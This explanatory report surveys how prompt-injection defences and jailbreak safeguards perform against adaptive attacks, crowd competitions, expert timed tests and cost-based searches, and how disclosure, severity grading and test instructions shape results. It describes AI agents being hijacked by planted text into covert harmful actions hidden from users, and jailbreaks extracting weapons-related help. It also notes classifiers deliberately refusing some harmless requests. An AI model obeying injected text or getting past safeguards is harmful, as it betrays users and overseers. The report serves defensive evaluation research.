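| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
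|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The headline figure of 90% depends partly on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack never succeeded more than 81% of the time, and Spotlighting lowered its success rate from 75% to 47%, which does not fit the researchers' conclusion that defences of this type add no robustness. They believe a larger budget would have raised the GPT-5 Mini figures, but did not test this. PIGuard was relatively successful, but the agent running on Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard switched on, compared with 74% without it.

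The fixed-attack figures in the table come from Nasr and colleagues, not the designers, so for these seven defences the gap is not strictly the designers' error. Even against the fixed attack, PromptGuard and Model Armor did barely better on Gemini than no defence.

### The competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges drew on ten models and five defences. Participants wrote their attacks by hand and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge, while the fixed attack beat none.

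At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of the automated attack. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the automated attack. Much of the crowd's strength seems to have come from its variety, as in the bug bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied.

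Single submissions rarely worked. With a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON on. If every submission had the same independent chance, an attacker would need on average about nine submissions without a defence and about 250 with MELON. That difference could matter on a service that suspends users who keep trying.

But these rates also depend on who took part and how hard they tried. For five of the six models tested with the PromptGuard filter, submissions succeeded more often with it than without it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly have helped the attackers, so the participants or their effort must have differed between the two conditions.

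### Why a fixed set of attacks gives false comfort

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly against it on that model. AgentDojo dates from 2024, and developers have presumably trained newer models to resist attacks like the one it contains. Designers may also have built the defence being tested around the same well-known attacks.

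A fixed test can be too narrow as well as too old. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, re-examined StruQ and a similar defence, SecAlign. The defences' designers had reported success scores of 0.04 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, for computer-optimised attacks, but had mostly tested whether an attacker could make the model print one particular phrase. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of attack to make the model carry out a variety of tasks.

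| Defence | Designers' score | Existing attack, varied tasks | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

The paired scores are for two benchmarks that cover a wider range of tasks than the designers' own test of StruQ. On these benchmarks, StruQ lost most of its apparent strength before anyone had adapted an attack to it. The tests used only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other, so the exact scores are uncertain. Nasr and colleagues kept to the designers' narrow test, and their adaptive attack still succeeded every time.

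The choice of measure can also mislead. Designers of filters often report how well a filter ranks malicious text above harmless text. PromptGuard scored 0.92 out of 1 on this measure on one of the two benchmarks, but Jia and colleagues found that it flagged 89% of the harmless samples there as well as every attack. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect ranking score on both benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. After Jia and colleagues adapted the attack, it missed all of them.

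Some of the difference between fixed and adaptive results comes from trying more often. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares four defences on two models and reports that attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again. On one of the models, most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw the responses and so could not learn from them. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that average success rose from 57% to 80% when it repeated the same attacks 25 times without changing them.

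Adapting an attack to its target can also, on its own, make it much more successful. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks fairly well. The most successful existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the most successful new one worked 81% of the time. The testers measured this on tasks they had not used while writing the attacks, so the new attacks were not just fitted to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

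Other comparisons have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averages the highest attack success rate against each of several defences. On one small model the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often in all these comparisons, but the amount by which designers overestimated their defences varies too much for any single figure to represent AI defences in general.

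### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already seen this happen with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a classifier mislabels them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partly, under the conditions the designers had set. The two that held both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and even they left it wrong on more than half of the altered images. Designers responded by trying adaptive attacks of their own, and the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 of the defences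 they selected. All the design teams accepted that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply. The cycle has continued since, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence is yet satisfactory in practice. Nasr and colleagues think that designers now test language-model defences less well than designers tested image defences a decade ago.

### Defences that held against the attacks tried

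Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets, such as a login token, into a model's instructions and built an automated attacker that made ten attempts per round to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Adding security rules to the instructions failed at round 49, and placing the rules at both the beginning and the end lasted until round 277. None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a test that short would have made them look much safer than they were.

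Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks when output filtering was used. Ordinary program code outside the model checked each reply and blocked any that contained text from the secret instructions. The researchers describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two configurations that included the filter.

The finding of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter was almost certain to pass the test. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words copied from the instructions, and the filter blocked text from those same instructions. They acknowledge that a disguised secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

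Their results also show that the other defences did a little better than the summary suggests. Each of the prompt-based defences had failed alone. But when the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments from the model, and none extracted a secret during the test.

Progent, another design that held up, checks every action an AI agent tries to take against a set of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The paper's adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often, at 2.6%.

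This could mean that the defence was strong or that the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one kind of adaptive attack, and they suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They tested a small model on few tasks. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27%. Their company is building security tools based on this kind of design. Still, there is reason to expect such designs to be harder to beat, because an attacker who has persuaded the model must still get past the permission check.

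CaMeL, a system by researchers including some from Google DeepMind, goes further by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because the attack was bound to fail in most of their test cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL's designers state that it isn't meant to stop planted text that only makes the agent write something misleading, so readers know that they accepted this risk. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for designs like CaMeL and Progent still comes from fixed attacks, as it did for the 12 defences before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

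### Whether the tests were fair to the designers

Defenders might reply that a real attacker would have less information and patience. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and in the attacks on filters, their program received the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. They were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take.

In practice, breaking a defence often took little effort. On AgentDojo, the median number of tries before a success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, although this leaves out the cases where the attack failed. Attackers did not always need to know a defence's design, and the competitors did not know whether there was a defence at all. On one model, the attack beat MELON in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how MELON worked, and in 95% with full knowledge.

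The attacker's budget matters more against the strongest current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries and 66% at the full budget. Both figures describe the model fairly, but for attackers with different budgets. The same paper describes an older adaptive attack that broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, so a designer who relied on that attack would also have been reassured.

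These tests also leave out much of what protects a finished product. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that Google DeepMind tests the model directly, whereas the Gemini that people use has further safeguards. A company might also close an account that sends hundreds of strange requests.

Only some of the broken defences were research prototypes. Model Armor is a Google product, and Meta published PromptGuard for other developers to use. OpenAI had built another defence, Instruction Hierarchy, into GPT-4o mini. An existing attack on that model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used.

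The choice of defences is a more serious problem. Nasr and colleagues picked theirs for variety, not at random, and excluded the designs that their attack could not beat. Several of them work at Google, though, and they were willing to publish a result that reflected badly on one of the company's products. Tramèr and colleagues were stricter, taking only papers that major conferences had accepted, choosing one for each idea and reporting every result. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a full count, because they examined every defence at one conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, apart from two that came with mathematical proofs. They broke seven of the nine, which is probably a better guide to how often such claims fail than the 12 out of 12 or 13 out of 13 in the later studies.

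*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes how Zhan and colleagues also bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences they tried, each more than half the time. Researchers who attack a defence and fail have less to publish, so studies in which every defence fails may be over-represented.

### Failure to imagine or failure to test

Nearly all the designers had foreseen the route of attack. A defence against prompt injection is built with prompt injection in the threat model, so if it is broken, that is a failed control. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search had found. Tramèr and colleagues had reached the same view of image classifiers, where existing tools were enough to break the defences and the problem was "methodological rather than technical".

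One of the teams whose defences Athalye and colleagues broke had considered the successful attack but overestimated how hard it would be. The team's defence altered each image at random before classifying it, and the team dismissed an attack that allowed for all the possible alterations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

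MELON is a better candidate for a blind spot. According to Nasr and colleagues, it relies implicitly on the attacker not knowing about its hidden check, although its designers had published how it works. They may never have considered what someone who had read their paper would do. If so, they overlooked a kind of attacker, but that attacker still came in by the route MELON was guarding.

Carelessness explains only some of the failures. Many of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues studied had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to suit the new defence. But in one case the designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive. An attack with a better-chosen objective then reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%. Designers also have a reason to stop testing once their own attacks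 fail, because they can then publish the defence.

Designers can do some of this testing themselves. Google DeepMind continually runs adaptive attacks against its own models, and Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on a fixed test set. Some adaptive attacks can now be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that none could be, because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents attack image-classifier defences without human help, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real published defences. Designers could run such agents before publication to catch some of the failures that rival teams have so far found afterwards.

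## Competitions and timed expert tests of released AI models

Most of the defences in those studies were single techniques, and many were research prototypes. Models that companies sell have safety teams behind them and usually several layers of protection. Outsiders have tested these models by letting crowds attack them, timing experts' attacks and working out what a successful attack costs. These tests measure different things, so a model can seem nearly unbreakable in one test but be broken within hours in another.

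### A crowd of attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

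In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent did an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the attacker wrote one part of the material it read. To win, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of this.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would be higher if the organisers had counted only submitted attacks, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

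The gap between the models also looks different when measured by scenario. In the main rounds, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across the scenarios, each with the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would probably have broken it in about 30. Evidently, Opus's weaknesses or the participants' efforts were concentrated in certain scenarios.

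For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts and did not level off. But there were fewer separate weaknesses than successes, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. A participant could score again by changing a few words. Some models' totals climbed faster once someone had found a template that worked widely.

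The attackers also knew more than real ones would, because they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to this kind of attack. That is reasonable given the extra information, but the rates are averages over all participants, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert with the same information might succeed far more than once in 200 attempts on Opus.

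Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, to be fair to models that lack it. This may have made them easier to attack. When the organisers later replayed successful attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on.

### One template, nine models

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Two of the three strategies with the highest success rates were forms of persuasion that researchers had discussed well before the contest. The developers knew about prompt injection, and several had helped design the scenarios, so most of these attacks succeeded because controls failed.

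If one attack template works against nine models from different companies, their training probably left them with a shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues suspect it comes from how developers teach models to follow instructions. A company that uses a second model to check the first may gain little if both have the same weakness.

The organisers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one could therefore see a perfect score, even if the attacks are only weeks old. Many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model they had broken, so a single failed attempt is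 poor evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed.

### Earlier and later contests

A 2025 competition by Zou and colleagues had already shown that large crowds could test AI agents. It covered agents that use software tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, and attackers did not have to hide what they had done. The 2026 contest did require concealment, which made it harder to win, so a lower success rate would not show that models had improved.

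Also in 2025, Anthropic ran a public trial of classifiers it had designed to stop universal jailbreaks. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Finding a universal jailbreak is harder than winning a round of the prompt-injection contest, which requires tricking an agent into only one harmful action.

The newest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts, the lowest rate among the 24 models, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the highest. The range is similar to that in the earlier competition, although the models are newer. Defences may still have improved, because the tasks were different and the attackers have had longer to learn.

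Gray Swan also reports that 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers had broken a model, so roughly three in four had not. A contest that attracts only a few skilled people could easily end with a reassuring result, as Washington's voting trial might have without the Michigan team.

Gray Swan also runs private tests of how well new models' safeguards resist jailbreaks. In November, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the chances were 1.4% and 5.7%. These are among the most recent public figures for the strongest models, but they are for single attempts, and a determined attacker would make many.

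### Minutes and hours of expert time

Expert testers usually keep going until they succeed, so the useful measurement is how long they take. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. The jailbroken answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The best-known figure comes from tests of two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. Xander Davies, who leads this work at the institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had succeeded against every frontier model but that doing so had become much harder.

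The 40-fold figure compares two different tasks. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first model, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, which took seven hours. The 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the public weakness, so the first model might also have taken much longer if nobody had published it.

The first model had an unrepaired flaw, since its developer could have read about the weakness and blocked it. The second model's failure is more likely to reflect a blind spot, because the attack was new. But its developer had certainly prepared for some kinds of jailbreak, and outsiders who don't know which kinds can't tell whether the expert used an attack the developer hadn't anticipated or got past a safeguard meant to stop it.

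Two models are also too few to establish a trend. UK AISI found that progress was uneven, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even a well-defended model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Developers seem to have strengthened their defences where they expected the worst harm, so some of the weaker areas may be risks they chose to accept.

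More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI analysed data from an earlier public competition and found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of nearly the same strength among their 13 models, too weak to be statistically significant. Both attribute the differences in resistance mainly to how developers protect their models.

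In April 2026 the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, close to the seven hours in the earlier comparison. However, the targets and tasks may have differed too much for the two times to show whether defences had improved.

### The price of a jailbreak

An automated search can measure how much an attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI tested several companies' leading models in June and July 2026, after their release. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

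The team tried each combination on a small sample of harmful requests and kept only those that did well. It then tested these on a larger sample and finally on a full set of 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
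|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and about 2%. But the expert mostly succeeded in areas where random search had already done well. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover a different kind of weakness.

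The $14,000 cost of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit, and nobody has found a jailbreak at that price. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the team estimated how much an attacker would have to spend if such jailbreaks exist. There may be none among these combinations, in which case this search would never find one, however much an attacker spent.

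Like the institute's 10 minutes, the $58 leaves out much of the earlier work, because it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every area the team tested. But the technical report counts a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the random jailbreaks tended to work in only one. The announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok for cyber requests alone at $24.

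The counts are probably too low. The team used AI models to grade whether each response was harmful, and when people checked 600 of the grades, they found that the models had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, only just enough to count. But the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

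The zeros for the strongest models are the least informative results. FAR.AI's team left out adaptive attacks because they cost more to run, though it acknowledges that they can work well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The team also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the UK institute's experts had jailbroken in six hours. OpenAI may have blocked the institute's jailbreak by then, but FAR.AI's method could easily have missed it even if it still worked.

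Few of the weaknesses FAR.AI found look like blind spots. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that they all involved known classes of attack, and that other developers were already using defences against these attacks in their products. The makers of Grok and Gemini may have judged the protection too costly, put it off or built it badly. Any of these is more likely than that they had never heard of such attacks.

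Grok's makers seem to have fixed the problem with biological requests, for which the expert found 10 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, so blocking the attacks in one area evidently did not protect the rest.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clearer case of an unrepaired flaw, because a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked on it. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of their test requests. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the company can't patch copies people already have, but it could have trained the new model to resist the published jailbreak.

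### Before release and after it

When testers find a flaw before release, the company can fix it, so their results may describe a model that the public never uses. A jailbreak found after release works on a product that attackers can already use. FAR.AI's figures all come from testing after release. The competition figures come from members of the public, and the rules gave them unusual knowledge. UK AISI partners with developers, and its comparison of two models does not separate testing before release from testing afterwards.

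Claude Fable 5 shows how much the date of a test can matter. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access to it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak that unlocked cybersecurity abilities. The government lifted them on 30 June, after the problem was dealt with, and the model was available worldwide again the next day.

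FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its clean result applies to the repaired model. Testers before 9 June had either missed the jailbreak or judged it tolerable. Anthropic had built safeguards against misuse of the model for hacking, so it is more likely that those safeguards failed than that nobody had considered the threat, but the public account does not establish which happened.

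Anthropic has since explained that its classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. It set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin may stop attacks that its designers did not foresee, since a request has to look clearly safe to pass, but security staff doing legitimate work will also get more refusals.

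### Who receives the reports

People who find a jailbreak in a released model often have nowhere useful to report it. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite way to do so. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

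Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers and has contacts at others. Even so, Gleave and co-authors describe an uneven experience in which companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. FAR.AI has an interest in this argument because it finds jailbreaks for a living. But a company that grades reports about its own product also decides, in effect, how many serious jailbreaks the public has found. The curl project also grades reports about its own software, but it publishes much more about how it does so.

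CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed in June that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, take over part of this work. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it and its variants on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide when to tell the public. Testing on other models would be especially useful because the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked well on them.

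AI companies already share some of this information with each other. *FMF Information Sharing*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that the forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Such sharing could alert other companies to a weakness that surprised one of them, though outsiders can't see how often it does.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

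Software security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide which flaws to fix first. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, so a count of jailbreaks can give the same weight to one that produces a rude joke and one that produces a working cyberattack.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

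- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The four scores together set a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at level 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

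Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

A scale like this measures danger, which is a poor guide to whether the defenders were surprised. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of access, while one that took a specialist months to develop and is known only to a trusted tester gets none. Under the same rule, the UK institute's public biology jailbreak, which took 10 minutes, would score higher for ease of access than its new one, which took seven hours, although the new one is better evidence of something the developer had not foreseen.

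In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, names three criteria that closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Another scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives weight to how many models and companies a jailbreak affects. By that measure, the template that beat nine models in the prompt-injection contest would rank well above an attack that worked only on Opus 4.5, even though Opus was the hardest model to break.

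## How scope and instructions limit what a test can find

A red team is supposed to think of attacks that the defenders missed, but the defenders usually decide what the team may touch, what it should look for and what counts as success. If they base those decisions on the threat model they used to build the defence, any attack route missing from that model will probably be missing from the test too.

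A test's setup can limit what it finds in three ways. Rules can put a target or method off limits, as bug bounties do when they list the systems that hunters may test. Instructions can name certain harms, so that testers focus on those. Scoring can count only expected outcomes, as when a static test set measures a defence only against known attacks.

### What AI red-teamers are told to look for

Critics questioned AI red-teaming well before anyone measured the effect of its instructions. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent exercises and research and concluded that it was unclear what the term meant or what part the practice could play in regulation. They thought companies might use it effectively in private, but that presenting it to the public as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They also listed questions for anyone planning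 an exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) made the narrower criticism that testers concentrated on technical flaws in the models themselves.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues reported an experiment on red-teaming instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, time allowed and how precisely they named a risk. One exercise simply told people to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Some published reports did not describe the instructions.

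The researchers took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, UK AISI and the Korean university KAIST. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions on making a poison. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version. An automated method called PAIR refined the attacks, and the researchers ran them against five models with public weights. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

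| Kind of harm | Broadest instructions | Intermediate | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broadest and the most specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than the intermediate ones, but the most specific did well only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm makes a well-guarded model refuse, while a broad instruction leaves room for requests that get past its safeguards. On GLM-5.2, one such model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to about 5% with either of the others.

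The differences are small, and the instructions varied in subject as well as detail. Under loss of autonomy, the intermediate instructions were about copyright, and the most specific asked for a long passage from a novel. Some of the fall may be due to the change of subject rather than the narrower instructions.

Success rates differed more according to whether the instructions included examples or explicit definitions of harm. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples and 14.4% without, and 15.1% of the time with definitions and 18.7% without. These comparisons rest on only five sets of instructions, of which Anthropic's and UK AISI's had examples and Meta's and UK AISI's had definitions. The averages imply that attacks based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded roughly 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. Any other difference between those two sets, such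 as the 30-word message limit in Meta's original, could explain much of both results.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The kind of harm testers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they tested. But all the factors measured, including the target model, together explained only about a tenth of the variation in success.

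The attackers were AI agents using one attack method. People might respond to instructions quite differently. For instance, a bored or inventive tester may ignore an example that a model would copy. The main patterns did hold, however, when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

The experiment also measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered, so it is only indirect evidence for the researchers' conclusion that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The better argument for that conclusion is logical, because if nobody looked for a harm, its absence from the report is no evidence about the model.

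### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the threat model for American nuclear plants. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. Federal law requires the NRC to hold exercises at least once every three years in which mock attackers simulate threats that fit this description.

NRC inspectors tour the plant, study its defensive plan and write attack scenarios with help from US Special Operations Command. According to NRC staff, the plant then has two weeks to object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. In the exercise, attackers and guards use simulated weapons while a separate shift of guards protects the plant. The attackers try to "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably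 damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool.

Nuclear plants usually win their security exercises. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was "marginal" (the attackers destroyed part of the target set), and two were ineffective. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. Results were much worse in the 1990s. By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed, according to Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). Lyman, a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that plants have improved significantly since then.

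These results show how well guards cope with the attackers in the official description. They don't show how often guards would fail against attackers with greater numbers, better equipment or different methods, because the exercises never simulate them. Two plants could both pass every exercise even if only one could hold off a slightly larger force.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed this limit. Lyman writes that until then the main worries had been vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults, and that nobody had foreseen the use of hijacked jets as missiles. The attackers had considered a nuclear plant near New York but rejected it, partly because they wrongly believed that the airspace around it was protected. Even if every plant had passed every exercise before that day, the results would not have revealed the danger. On Lyman's account, the regulator, the plants and the mock attackers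 all shared this blind spot.

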